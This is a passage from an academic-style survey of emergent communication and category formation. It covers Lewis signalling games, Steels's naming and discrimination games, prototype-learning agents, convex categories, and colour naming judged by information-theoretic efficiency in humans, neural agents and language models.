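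Much of the difficulty comes from the learning rule, which never weakens a habit that sometimes succeeds. If failure also removes a ball, with at least one of each kind always left in the urn, 99.2 per cent of four-state runs succeed, compared with 78.1 per cent without punishment. But removing two balls for each failure and adding only one for each success lowers the rate to 76 per cent. Adding a spare signal also helps. In another set of three-state runs, it cut failures from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent, although the resulting codes contained synonyms. Barrett and Zollman found that several ways of forgetting old experience also improve the odds. Partial pooling is therefore a hazard for simple learners, but hardly an obstacle to conventions in general.

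A convention in Lewis's sense usually belongs to a population, and whether a population settles on one depends on who meets whom. In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Lipowska and Lipowski (2018) had 100,000 agents choose between two words for one object. One word took over when any agent could meet any other, but when agents met only their neighbours on a grid, they formed patches, each with its own word, that stopped growing before either word had spread across the whole grid. The takeover also depended on a learning rule in which the chance of using a word grew with the square of its past successes. Under the ordinary urn rule, no word came to dominate.

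### How much information a signal carries

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities of the states. For a signal $m$ the quantity is

$$I(m)=\sum_{s} p(s\mid m)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid m)}{p(s)}$$

A state that the signal rules out contributes nothing to the sum. With three equally likely states, a signal that occurs in only one of them raises its probability from 1/3 to 1, so it carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The shared signal in Barrett's pooled run raises the probabilities of B and C from 1/3 to 1/2 each, so it carries $2\times\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{1/2}{1/3}$, or about 0.58 bits. The two signals for state A still carry 1.58 bits each, because a synonym does not make a signal less informative. Weighting the signals by how often the sender uses them gives an average of 0.92 bits.

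The measure depends only on the sender's rule and the probabilities of the states. If the receiver does a wrong act every time, the signals still carry 1.58 bits about the states. They carry just as much about the acts if each signal always leads to its own wrong act. A high score therefore doesn't show that the agents communicate successfully, as Skyrms himself points out.

Skyrms describes what a signal conveys, as well as how much, by listing its effect on the probability of each state. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) simplify this list to the probability of each state given the signal, which they call informational content. For the shared signal, these probabilities are 0 for A and 0.5 each for B and C, which could be put into words as "B or C".

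They add a second kind, functional content, which depends on the states in which acting on the signal helps to keep the agents' rules in place. Without signals, the receiver could win a third of the time by always doing the same act. After the shared signal, it wins 62 per cent of the time in state B and 38 per cent in state C. These rates exceed one third by 29 and 5 percentage points, so state B accounts for about 86 per cent of the benefit and state C about 14 per cent. The functional content is still "B or C", but heavily weighted towards B. If the receiver did act B more than two thirds of the time, acting on the signal in state C would no longer beat the baseline, and the content would be just "B".

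One advantage of functional content is that it allows signals to be false. In a courtship game that Shea and colleagues discuss, high-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males sometimes do. The signal rules out neither kind of male, so its informational content cannot be stated as a proposition. But the female's response benefits both parties only if the male is of high quality. The functional content is therefore "high quality", and a low-quality male who sends the signal sends a false one. A drawback is that functional content exists only at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. Early in urn learning, a signal may already carry some information but has no functional content.

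### A report or an order?

In a perfect two-state system, a signal carries one bit of information about the state and one bit about the act. A builder's call of "slab" therefore carries as much information about which stone the wall needs as about which stone the assistant will bring. Neither kind of information determines whether the signal is a report or an order, and ordinary referential games leave that question open.

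Lewis classified signals by who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative, meaning that it works as a report, if the sender follows a fixed rule and the receiver must judge what to do. It is imperative if the sender must judge and the receiver follows a fixed rule. In the simplest game neither deliberates, and the signal is neutral. Simon Huttegger later applied the distinction to evolutionary models, where deliberation has to be represented as a difference in the agents' behaviour.

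Skyrms's two quantities can help distinguish reports from orders. Suppose the wall is equally likely to need a slab or a beam, and the assistant can also see whether the scaffold is safe, which it is half the time. If it isn't safe, he should wait. The call "slab" still carries one bit about the wall, but now only half a bit about what he will do, since he may bring a slab or wait, so the call looks like a report. If the builder checked the scaffold instead and called "slab", "beam" or "wait", and the assistant obeyed, the calls would look like orders.

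The amounts of information are not enough to tell an order from a report. If a lazy assistant ignored half the calls at random, "slab" would also carry one bit about the wall and half a bit about the act, but it would still be an order. The difference depends on whether the assistant's departures from a fixed response are useful, and therefore on payoffs as well as probabilities. This fits a remark by Shea and colleagues that Huttegger's distinction suggests a role for function in defining content.

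### What the model takes for granted

Convention explains how agents can coordinate without prior agreement, but not where the states come from. The sender in the urn model has a separate urn for each state, so it must already be able to tell the states apart and recognise each one when it recurs. If a slab and a beam looked the same to the sender, it would draw from one urn for both and could never learn to give them different signals.

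Agents can learn to use one signal for several states, even when the sender can tell those states apart. Skyrms describes a game with three states but only two signals and two acts. Act 1 is right for state 1 and act 2 for state 3. In state 2, act 1 has a payoff of $1-e$ and act 2 has a payoff of $e$. The best code groups state 2 with state 3 if $e$ is more than one half, and with state 1 if $e$ is less than one half. The signals stand for groups of states, which is a step towards categories, but the payoffs alone determine the groups. Barrett concludes from a more complex model that the apparent natural kinds in such a language would reflect "arbitrary, but pragmatically useful distinctions".

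The states also form a bare list, with no two more alike than any other two, so grouping a red circle with a blue square is as natural as grouping it with a red square. A new object would need a new urn, and nothing the sender has learned about the others would carry over to it. William Harms, whose proposal Shea and colleagues discuss, was concerned about how anyone could divide the world into states objectively, so he described the game in terms of the sender's sensory states and the payoffs. The division then depends on the sender's senses, but it still has to be in place before the first round.

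## How games divide a continuous world into categories

Lewis's sender starts with a list of states, but a camera or a chemical sensor produces numbers that vary continuously. Two red objects almost never give identical readings, so an agent that treated every reading as a separate state would hardly ever meet the same state twice. Agents therefore have to ignore some differences, and those in a population have to ignore roughly the same ones for their words to be useful.

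### Label, representation, category and concept

Suppose an agent uses the word "zapose" for medium-sweet wines. The word is a label. The numbers inside the agent that determine when it uses the label, such as a typical sugar content, are an internal representation. The wines that the agent treats alike form a category. Another agent could have the same category but a different label or a different representation, such as one based on density.

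A concept here is an ability to apply a category consistently to new instances and across contexts and tasks. This gives a test with three parts, and an agent can pass some and fail others. The agent should be able to categorize wines it never encountered in training. It should treat a wine in much the same way whatever the distractors are, which rules out a signal that means "the sweeter of these two". And it should be able to use the distinction outside the game in which it learned it, for example to sort bottles or choose one for a meal.

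*Lexical Consensus* (2026) sets a related standard for words that experimenters introduce from outside. A new word must become a stable, bidirectional and socially shared mapping over perception. "Bidirectional" means that the agent can get from the thing to the word and from the word to the thing. The test for a concept, by contrast, requires neither a word nor a second agent, so a solitary agent could pass it. Steels's method starts with such an agent.

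### Steels's two games

In the discrimination game, an agent learns to tell things apart without using words. Each of its sensory channels, such as horizontal position or brightness, gives a value between 0 and 1.

1. The agent sees several objects, one of which is the topic.
2. It looks for a category that covers the topic and none of the other objects.
3. If it finds one, it has won, and the category becomes a little stronger.
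4. If it doesn't, it makes a finer distinction, for example by cutting one channel's range in half.

Suppose the topic is at horizontal position 0.3 and the only other object is at 0.8. An agent with no categories cannot tell them apart, so it divides the range at 0.5 into "left" and "right". If it later meets objects at 0.3 and 0.1, "left" covers both, so it divides the left half again at 0.25. It also discards distinctions it rarely uses. Its categories therefore become about as fine as its surroundings require. But if the object at 0.3 was also the darker one, the agent could have divided the brightness channel instead and done just as well. Two agents in the same surroundings can therefore easily end up with different categories.

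In the naming game, agents invent words, adopt them from each other and keep those that work. The game solves a different problem, which is how a population comes to agree on words. In the basic version, the objects are known individuals, so an agent that sees where its partner is pointing knows what the word names. Real robots don't have this advantage, because an object looks different from different angles. Nevens and colleagues note that moving the game from simulation to the real world required more robust and fine-grained models.

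Steels and his collaborators combined the two games in the Talking Heads experiment in the late 1990s. Pairs of cameras faced a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it, and software agents took turns using the cameras as bodies. The sender chose a shape and played a discrimination game to find a category that singled it out, such as "left". It then said its best word for that category, or invented one. The receiver looked up the category it associated with the word and pointed to the shape that fitted. If it chose wrongly or had no category for the word, the sender pointed to the right shape, and the receiver played its own discrimination game to find a possible meaning for the word.

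As in Wittgenstein's examples, the pointing was ambiguous. If a shape was both the leftmost and the darkest, a new word for it could mean either "left" or "dark". *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots* calls this referential uncertainty. Eventually the sender used the word for a pale shape on the left, and a receiver that had taken it to mean "dark" failed and lowered the score of the link between the word and that meaning.

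Agents also used a category more if they could express and understand it in words, so categories that only one agent had tended to fall out of use. *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this kind of process as evolution within the language instead of in the genes. Agents produce variants as they solve problems, and variants survive if they communicate successfully and take less effort to process. Over hundreds of thousands of games, the Talking Heads agents developed shared words for positions, sizes and colours. The designers had chosen which dimensions the agents measured, so the agents discovered only where to divide each one.

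### Colour categories with and without language

Agents with the same sensors, way of learning and environment might arrive at the same categories without talking. Steels and Belpaeme tested this in their 2005 simulations of colour. Their agents perceived each colour as a point in a three-dimensional space where distances roughly match the differences people see. A category was a network of units, each of which responded most strongly to one colour and less to colours further away. An agent that failed to distinguish a colour from others either created a new category or added a unit to an existing one.

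In one condition, the agents played only discrimination games, each on its own. They became good at telling colours apart, but their categories differed from agent to agent, because each had met a different sequence of colours and had patched its categories as it went along. In another condition, they also played a naming game, and success with a word strengthened the category behind it. The categories within a population then became much more alike. Separate populations still arrived at different systems, so the shared categories were not simply the ones that the colours themselves dictated. (In a further set of simulations, categories evolved genetically, and this could also make a population's categories alike.)

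The simulation is good evidence that communication can align categories, and that identical equipment doesn't guarantee alignment. It is weaker evidence about people, because its designers wrote the rule by which success with words strengthens a category, and it doesn't show that children learn colours by anything like this rule. A stronger innate bias, or a world whose colours formed distinct clusters, might also have made the solitary agents agree.

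### When near misses count

In Lewis's game, every wrong act earns nothing, so the payoffs give the agents no reason to group similar things together. This changes if a near miss earns more than a distant one. Suppose there are ten equally likely shades of grey, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and only two signals, A and B. The sender sees a shade, and the receiver has to mix a paint to match it. Their penalty is the square of the distance between the shade and the paint.

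The best code uses A for shades 1 to 5 and B for shades 6 to 10. The receiver answers A with shade 3 and B with shade 8, the averages of the two groups, and the mean penalty is 2. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own rule. The halfway point between 3 and 8 is 5.5, so for every shade the sender uses the signal that gets the closer answer.

Gerhard Jäger, a linguist, proved a much more general result in *The Evolution of Convex Categories* (2007). A category is convex if everything between any two of its members also belongs to it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had proposed that natural properties are convex regions of a space of qualities. Jäger showed that the evolution of signalling strategies produces convex categories under broad conditions, as long as payoffs fall with distance, so one need not assume convexity.

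The core of the argument is short. Let the receiver answer signal A with the point $r_A$ and signal B with the point $r_B$. A sender doing its best uses A for a point $x$ whenever $r_A$ is at least as close as $r_B$:

$$|x-r_A|^2\le|x-r_B|^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2x\cdot(r_B-r_A)\le|r_B|^2-|r_A|^2$$

The $x^2$ terms cancel, so the boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. With more signals, each category is the region on its own side of several such boundaries, so it is always convex. The receiver's answer to each signal works like a prototype, and the category consists of whatever is closer to that answer than to any other.

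This argument does not determine where the boundaries fall. Suppose that customers start to care more about very dark paint, so that errors on shades 9 and 10 count ten times as much. The shades are the same and equally common, and the agents see as well as before, but their old code no longer works best. The table shows what happens if the agents take turns adjusting.

| Step | Shades for A | Answer to A | Shades for B | Answer to B | Halfway point |
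|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 1–5 | 3.0 | 6–10 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Receiver adjusts to the new penalties | 1–5 | 3.0 | 6–10 | 9.17 | 6.09 |
| Sender moves shade 6 | 1–6 | 3.0 | 7–10 | 9.17 | 6.09 |
| Receiver adjusts again | 1–6 | 3.5 | 7–10 | 9.32 | 6.41 |

The receiver mixes a darker paint for B to reduce errors in the cases with the largest penalties. That paint is a poor match for shade 6, so the sender starts calling shade 6 "A". After that, neither agent gains by changing. The boundary between A and B has moved, even though shade 6 and the penalty for getting it wrong are the same as before.

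Payoffs can also make the best categories non-convex. Suppose the ten shades are now the colours of a fruit, which is unripe at 1 to 3, ripe at 4 to 7 and rotten at 8 to 10, and the receiver can either eat it or leave it. The best two-signal code uses one signal for ripe fruit and the other for unripe or rotten fruit. The second category isn't convex in colour, because ripe fruit lies between its two parts. This is consistent with Jäger's result, which requires that similar things call for similar responses, but similarity has to be judged by the purpose at hand.

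In *Games and Kinds* (2019), the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor questions the view that natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together, and that our words can be expected to track these clusters. She gives two reasons. First, a code can group similar things together and still be partly conventional. For instance, a square patch of evenly spread colours can be divided into left and right halves or into top and bottom halves, and both codes work equally well. Second, words evolve to support successful action, so if success depends on something other than the clusters, the words will track that instead.

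A defender of natural kinds can reply that clusters are useful because they support prediction; something that looks and sounds like a duck probably also swims like one. This is often true, but it is a claim about which actions succeed, so it fits within O'Connor's framework. Her models show that words could depart from the clusters, but they don't measure how often this happens. If agents in an experiment invent a category that matches a human one, this may be because the reward made the same differences matter. A different reward might have produced a different category from the same pictures.

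### Agents that build weighted prototypes

Artificial intelligence groups in Brussels and Namur have returned to Steels's approach with larger datasets. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, gave agents no words or categories at the start. Each word that an agent acquires has three parts: a label, a score for past success, and a prototype. For every sensor $i$, the prototype holds a typical value $\mu_i$, a spread $\sigma_i$ and a weight $\omega_i$ that represents how much the sensor matters to the word. The similarity between a prototype $c$ and an object with readings $x_i$ is

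$$\text{sim}(c,x)=\sum_i\frac{\omega_i}{\sum_k\omega_k}\;e^{-|x_i-\mu_i|/\sigma_i}$$

One agent's word "zapose" came to depend on a single sensor, residual sugar, with a typical value of 12.34 grams per litre and a spread of 1.39. A wine with 12.34 grams per litre has a similarity of 1 to that typical value, and a wine with 13.73 grams, one spread higher, has a similarity of about 0.37.

In each round, two of the ten agents see the same three to ten objects through their own sensors. The sender considers every word whose prototype is more similar to the target than to any distractor. It chooses the word with the best combination of past success and margin over the closest distractor. If no word qualifies, it invents one and uses its sensor readings of the target as the first prototype. The receiver points to the object most similar to its own prototype for the word, and the sender then shows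 it the target.

After the round, the agents update their words' scores much as in earlier naming games, except that the competing words closest in meaning lose the most. Without seeing any other agent's prototypes, both agents also shift their own typical values and spreads to accommodate the target. They raise the weights of sensors that helped distinguish it from the distractors and lower the others.

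Botoko Ekila and colleagues ran this procedure on images of simple geometric objects, chemical analyses of wine, and credit card transactions. After a million rounds, agents succeeded more than 99.6 per cent of the time in each domain on objects outside the training data. Conventionality, the chance that the receiver would have used the same word in the sender's place, was 94 per cent for the geometric objects and about 88 per cent for the other two. For the geometric objects, the average vocabulary peaked at about 90 words and then shrank to about 50 as words fell out of use.

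The researchers could work out how the agents used many of the words. "Demoxu" depended on three measures of size, and the agent whose prototype they examined used it for small spheres 73 per cent of the time. "Bogezi" referred to a narrow range of one statistical component of the card transactions, a category that has no human word and no known use for people. It was useful to the agents because it distinguished one transaction from another, the only thing their game rewarded.

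These agents pass the first part of the test for a concept, since their words work for new objects. They do fairly well on the second, because the prototype stays the same from one scene to the next, although the other wines present affect whether the agent uses the word for a given wine. They haven't been tested on the third, putting old words to new uses, because they play only one game. Agents trained on geometric objects and then on wine remained as good at the first domain as before (99.6 per cent), but this shows only that they remember old words.

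One test used unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape. In training, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. When the two sets of colours were swapped, the success rate stayed at 99.6 per cent. This result is less informative than it seems, because a word only has to single out an object, and the 20 features include the object's size and position. The agents may often have succeeded without relating colour to shape.

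### Agents that perceive differently

Because each agent builds its own prototypes, two agents can use the same word but represent its meaning differently. Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested the limits of this with the geometric objects by giving the agents different or unreliable sensors.

| Condition | Success (%) | Conventionality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All agents have all 20 sensors | 99.7 | 93.9 |
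| Each agent has its own random 19 | 98.5 | 89.7 |
| Each agent has its own random 10 | 85.6 | 59.0 |
| Each agent loses 1 sensor halfway through | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Each agent loses 10 sensors halfway through | 90.0 | 66.6 |
| Sensors have large, constant calibration errors | 99.6 | 93.7 |
| Readings have light random noise | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Readings have heavy random noise | 87.0 | 46.6 |

Constant calibration errors do no harm because they cancel out in the formula. If an agent's sugar sensor always reads too high, the typical values in its prototypes are too high by the same amount, so the difference $x_i-\mu_i$ stays the same. Noise that changes from round to round doesn't cancel out.

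The problem is the mismatch between agents' sensors rather than having only ten of them, since populations with ten matching sensors still succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time. An agent that can't measure colour must connect a colour word to something else that happens to occur with that colour, and this connection sometimes fails. Agents that lost ten sensors halfway through did better than agents that never had them, so a convention established in good conditions remains partly useful after conditions worsen.

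Conventionality falls faster than success in the difficult conditions, because an agent can understand a word it would not have chosen, much as a person who says "sofa" understands "couch".

A larger study from Brussels and Namur, published in the journal *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, extends the method to 37 datasets. These include wine chemistry, NASA's data on planets outside the solar system, and images of birds and faces, according to 张's report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (2026). Spider's Web's *AI stworzyła własny język, choć nikt jej nie kazał. To przerażające* (2026) describes a standard set-up of ten agents, a million training rounds and 100,000 test rounds, with success above 99 per cent in some tasks. Agents could also agree on words when they received different information about the objects. The range of data makes it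 unlikely that the method depends on a peculiarity of the three original datasets. The agents are still picking out objects for each other, so the study doesn't show whether the method works for other tasks.

### Prototypes and family resemblance

Prototypes look like a natural way to implement family resemblance, Wittgenstein's idea that the members of a category may share no single feature. The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis connected the two in 1975, when they found that people judge a member of a category as more typical when it shares more features with the other members. The similarity formula has some of the right properties. It adds up the contributions of the sensors, so a good match on some can make up for a poor match on others. Membership comes in degrees, and it has no fixed boundary because the word applies to whatever fits best in the scene.

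In practice, though, the learning rule works against family resemblance. It lowers the weight of an unhelpful sensor five times as fast as it raises the weight of a helpful one, and weights near zero tend to stay there. "Zapose" ended up with one relevant sensor, so its members share a single feature, their sugar content. This is close to the kind of definition that Wittgenstein said "game" doesn't have. In related work with neural networks, Toquebiau and colleagues found symbols that go with several features at once, including one that tended to go with smiling, young, blond faces. This is closer to family resemblance, though the symbol may combine these features simply because they are correlated in the photographs.

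A deeper problem is that a prototype has only one centre, whereas some of Wittgenstein's games are linked only through other games, as tennis might link chess to throwing a ball against a wall. Suppose half the members of a category have a value of 0.1 on some sensor and half have 0.9. The prototype then has a typical value of 0.5 and a spread of 0.4. An object at 0.5 is unlike every member, yet it gets a perfect similarity of 1 on that sensor, while the members get 0.37. The colour categories of Steels and Belpaeme were more flexible, because a network of several units can cover separate or irregular regions.

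People seem to extend words in a way that suits such categories. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), pairs of people referred repeatedly to abstract shapes, and the experiment tracked how they applied the resulting conventions to shapes they hadn't discussed. The study suggests this may help explain how categories grow by "chaining", in which a word passes from one thing to a related thing, then to another. An agent that remembered individual examples and compared each new object with the nearest one could build such a chain, but it could compare them only on what its designers had given it sensors for. Whether something is a game depends partly on what the players are trying to do and why, and no sensor in the agent experiments measures that.

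## Colour words and efficient category systems

It is easier to judge whether agents have invented good categories for colours than for wines or card transactions, because there is more to compare them with. Colour varies continuously, so speakers of every language have to settle where one colour word stops and the next begins. The World Color Survey asked speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies to name the same 330 colour chips. Agents can name these chips too, so researchers can compare their vocabularies directly with human ones. Researchers also have CIELAB, a three-dimensional map in which colours that look alike to people lie close together.

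### Complexity and accuracy

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, proposed that languages balance two quantities. In their model, the sender sees a colour chip but has only a blurred impression of its colour, represented by a probability distribution $m$ over colours, centred on the chip. The sender uses word $w$ with probability $q(w\mid m)$. An ideal receiver, who knows how the sender uses words, infers from the word the probability $\hat m_w(u)$ of each colour $u$.

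The complexity of the naming system is the information that words carry about the sender's impressions, and its accuracy is the information that they carry about the colours themselves:

$$I(M;W)=\sum_{m,w}p(m)\,q(w\mid m)\log_2\frac{q(w\mid m)}{q(w)}\qquad I(W;U)=\sum_{w,u}q(w)\,\hat m_w(u)\log_2\frac{\hat m_w(u)}{p(u)}$$

Both are averages of Skyrms's measure of the information in a signal, with impressions as the states in the first and colours in the second. Complexity counts as a cost, because it is the number of bits the sender has to pack into words. The best system for a given trade-off has the lowest value of

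$$F_\beta=I(M;W)-\beta\,I(W;U)$$

where $\beta$ is the value of a bit of accuracy relative to the cost of a bit of complexity. This is the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant.

Suppose there are six equally common shades of grey, numbered from 1 (darkest) to 6 (lightest). The sender's impression assigns probability 1/2 to the shade it sees and 1/4 to each neighbour. Shades 1 and 6 have only one neighbour, so when the sender sees one of them, that shade gets 3/4. If one word covers shades 1 to 3 and another covers shades 4 to 6, hearing the first word changes the receiver's probabilities for the six shades, in order, from 1/6 each to 1/3, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12, 0 and 0.

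| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| Two words: 1–3, 4–6 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Two words: 1, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 6 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Three words: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| A word for each shade | 2.58 | 1.31 |

The efficiency frontier is the highest accuracy achievable at each level of complexity. The alternating two-word system is far below it, since the other two-word system is just as simple and much more accurate. The third word adds 0.58 bits of complexity for 0.31 bits of accuracy, a worse rate than the second word. Whether it is worth adding depends on $\beta$. Among the systems in the table, one word is best if $\beta$ is below about 1.37, two words up to 1.86, three up to 3.70, and six above that. Efficiency alone is not enough to choose among them, since a language with a single colour word would be perfectly efficient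 even though it could not distinguish any colours.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that all the languages they examined, including English, lie close to the frontier, with $\beta$ only slightly above 1. To test whether any sensible system would do as well, they made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its colour words around the hue circle. For 93 per cent of languages, the real system had a better trade-off than every variant. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* adds some historical evidence, reporting that colour naming in Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, changed over four decades while staying close to the frontier.

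### Neural agents on the frontier

In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had untaught agents play a simple referential game. The sender saw one colour chip and sent one of 1,024 words, and the receiver chose between that chip and one distractor. The agents were rewarded only for winning. The distractor could be fairly similar to the target in some games and had to be very different in others.

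The resulting systems were about as close to the frontier as human ones. They also fell within the same narrow range of complexity, between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, whereas a separate word for every chip would take about 8.4. The agents could have won more often with richer vocabularies. Systems that the researchers built with a clustering algorithm won every round but needed 3.1 to 5.4 bits, while the most successful agents won 95 to 99 per cent of rounds with 2.2 to 2.7 bits. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed only runs that reached 95 per cent success, which sets a minimum complexity but doesn't explain why complexity stayed so low.

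They suspected that the discrete channel was responsible, so they let the sender transmit blends of words during training, with higher temperatures giving smoother blends. All agents used single words when tested. Agents trained with single words developed the simplest systems. Complexity rose with temperature, and at the highest temperature the systems were also clearly less efficient. The single-word agents learned by REINFORCE and the others by Gumbel-Softmax, so the comparison between temperatures is cleaner evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

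This is a good result because it comes from an intervention nobody could carry out on a human language. But a discrete channel doesn't always keep complexity in the human range. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) used a reconstruction game from *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020). The receiver had to pick the target from the whole palette, with partial credit for similar colours. These agents also sent single words and learned by REINFORCE, yet many of their systems were more complex than any in the survey. Picking one chip out of 330 rewards precision much more than ruling out one distractor does, so the human-like range in the earlier experiment is probably due in part to the choice of game.

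### Efficient systems that no language uses

Carlsson and colleagues also found that a colour-naming system can be highly efficient without resembling a human one. They generated 800 artificial systems of three to ten words by choosing random chips as prototypes and naming each colour mostly after the nearest prototypes. All were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than the human systems, but 38 per cent were clearly unlike the system of any surveyed language. Convexity doesn't distinguish human systems either. Dividing the palette into vertical strips by hue gives convex categories that a neural network learns easily, but they are neither human-like nor especially efficient.

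Something else must therefore select among the efficient systems. Carlsson and colleagues propose iterated learning, in which each generation of agents learns from a sample of the previous generation's naming. On its own, this made vocabularies too simple, and about 6 per cent of runs ended with one word for everything. Combined with the game, it produced systems in the human range that resembled human ones more than the random systems did. When started from the 38 per cent of systems that were unlike any language, the process made them more human-like and slightly more efficient. With three-word vocabularies, most runs ended near the human pattern, even though the theoretical optimum is different. *Historical constraints on the evolution of efficient color naming* (2023) argues that a language's existing colour vocabulary also constrains how the language evolves.

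Efficiency also depends on which colours people need to talk about, which enters the formulas as $p(m)$. Zaslavsky and colleagues had no direct record of this, so they estimated a single distribution for all languages from the naming data. To guard against circularity, they tested each language with an estimate made from other languages. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues later inferred these needs separately for 130 languages and found that the need to talk about some regions of colour space was 30 times that for others. Allowing for these differences improved predictions of how each language names colours. A system that looks inefficient under one set of needs may be efficient under another, so a researcher who can adjust the needs has some freedom to make a language look efficient.

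### Training agents to be efficient

In 2022, Tucker, Levy and colleagues, in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, made the trade-off part of the training. Their agents maximise a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\lambda_U\,\text{utility}+\lambda_I\,\text{informativeness}-\lambda_C\,\text{complexity}$$

Utility is success in the task, while informativeness is how well the receiver can reconstruct the sender's impression, whatever the task. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, explains the difference with a passenger who has two words for telling an inattentive driver which way the car is pointing. For driving straight, the most useful words mean "straight" and "veering". The most informative words each cover half the circle of directions,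 so they could fail to distinguish straight from veering but would help with other tasks, such as turning left.

In the colour game, raising the weight on complexity moved the agents along the frontier through the whole human range. On a dissimilarity score where 0 means identical, the average distance between a human language and the nearest agent system was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for agents trained only to win and 0.18 for the theoretical optimum. The agents' efficiency is expected, since their training rewarded it. Their similarity to human languages is more interesting because no human colour words entered the training, although the colour space and the distribution of needs came from Zaslavsky and colleagues.

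Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (2024), applied the same objective to photographs of everyday scenes, with visual features from a pretrained network. They trained 270 pairs of agents with different weights, then compared the agents' words with the names that English speakers gave the objects. The best match came from weights of 0.005 on utility, 0.98 on informativeness and 0.015 on complexity. (The three terms have different scales, so these numbers aren't shares of importance.)

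| Training | Rounds won | Difference from English in vocabulary size | Mismatch with English categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 95% | 559 words | 0.84 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 1,687 words | 0.60 |
| Best match to English | 72% | 22 words | 0.55 |

Agents that trained only to win were the best players but had far less human-like categories, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a harder game will eventually produce human concepts. Even with these weights, which the researchers picked because they fitted English best, the mismatch was 0.55, which is large on a scale where 0 means identical.

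### Language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 language models on the survey's chips, giving each colour as amounts of red, green and blue. Many models named colours quite differently from English speakers, but two of the best, Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B, came close. An earlier paper, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), found that GPT-4 was broadly human-like but overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people.

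A model could get English colour words right because it has read a lot about colours, so Imel and Zaslavsky ran a version of iterated learning with invented words. They showed a model triples of numbers with random labels such as "tovo", called the numbers only "features", and asked it to label all 330 chips. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. In chains with four of the stronger models, the category systems moved from random to near the frontier, mostly within about four rounds, and came to resemble those of human languages. Only Gemini covered the full human range of complexity, while the other three drifted towards very simple systems.

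Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models have a human-like bias towards efficiency and aren't merely imitating their training data. Because the words were invented, the models can't simply have copied English, but they may still have learned from text which triples of numbers stand for similar colours, since colour codes are common on the web. Two of the paper's other results suggest that this matters. All the models did badly at English colour naming when the colours were given as CIELAB coordinates, which are closer to human perception but presumably much rarer in text. And when Gemini had to categorise circles that differed in size and in the angle of a spoke, it did badly with pairs of numbers and needed pictures. The researchers' explanation is that no text would have connected those numbers with anything visible. They leave open where the bias comes from.

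### What the colour space contributes

Every efficiency score depends on a prior judgement of which colours are alike. The alternating code for greys scored only 0.06 because neighbouring shades looked alike. For an observer who ordered the shades by similarity as 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6, the alternating code would score 0.73 and the dark–light code 0.40.

In most of the neural experiments, that judgement comes from CIELAB. Chaabouni and colleagues used it for the agents' input, for choosing distractors and for measuring efficiency. They conclude that efficient colour naming doesn't depend on biological constraints specific to humans. This seems right about the pressure towards efficiency, which arose in networks with no human body or brain, but less convincing about where the categories fall, because CIELAB is itself a model of human vision. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient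 human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, note that the space of meanings is the only part of their framework specific to colour. A better test would give agents the colour vision of a bee and check whether their colour categories still resembled human ones.

However, agents given a human colour space do not necessarily develop human categories. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first taught agents English colour words, with colours represented in CIELAB, and then had them play a referential game with two distractors. Success rose from 87 to 94 per cent, but the words moved away from their English meanings. Average convexity, the share of the region spanned by a word that the word actually covers, fell from 0.60 to 0.24. When the sender played with 30 receivers in turn, convexity recovered to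 0.31, close to English speakers' 0.32, but the words drifted even further from English. Matching people on one summary number is therefore weak evidence of having the same categories. Showing the agents more examples of rare words during the initial teaching reduced the drift.

### Efficient categories and concepts

An efficiency score doesn't directly test whether categories work for new instances, in different contexts or in other tasks, as concepts must. Chaabouni and colleagues computed the score over the same 330 chips the agents had trained on. Their sender never saw the distractor, so its words couldn't depend on context, and the agents played only one game. Like Skyrms's measure, the score also doesn't reflect how well the actual receiver understood. Like Steels and Belpaeme's solitary agents, the network in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*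 had colour categories without communicating.

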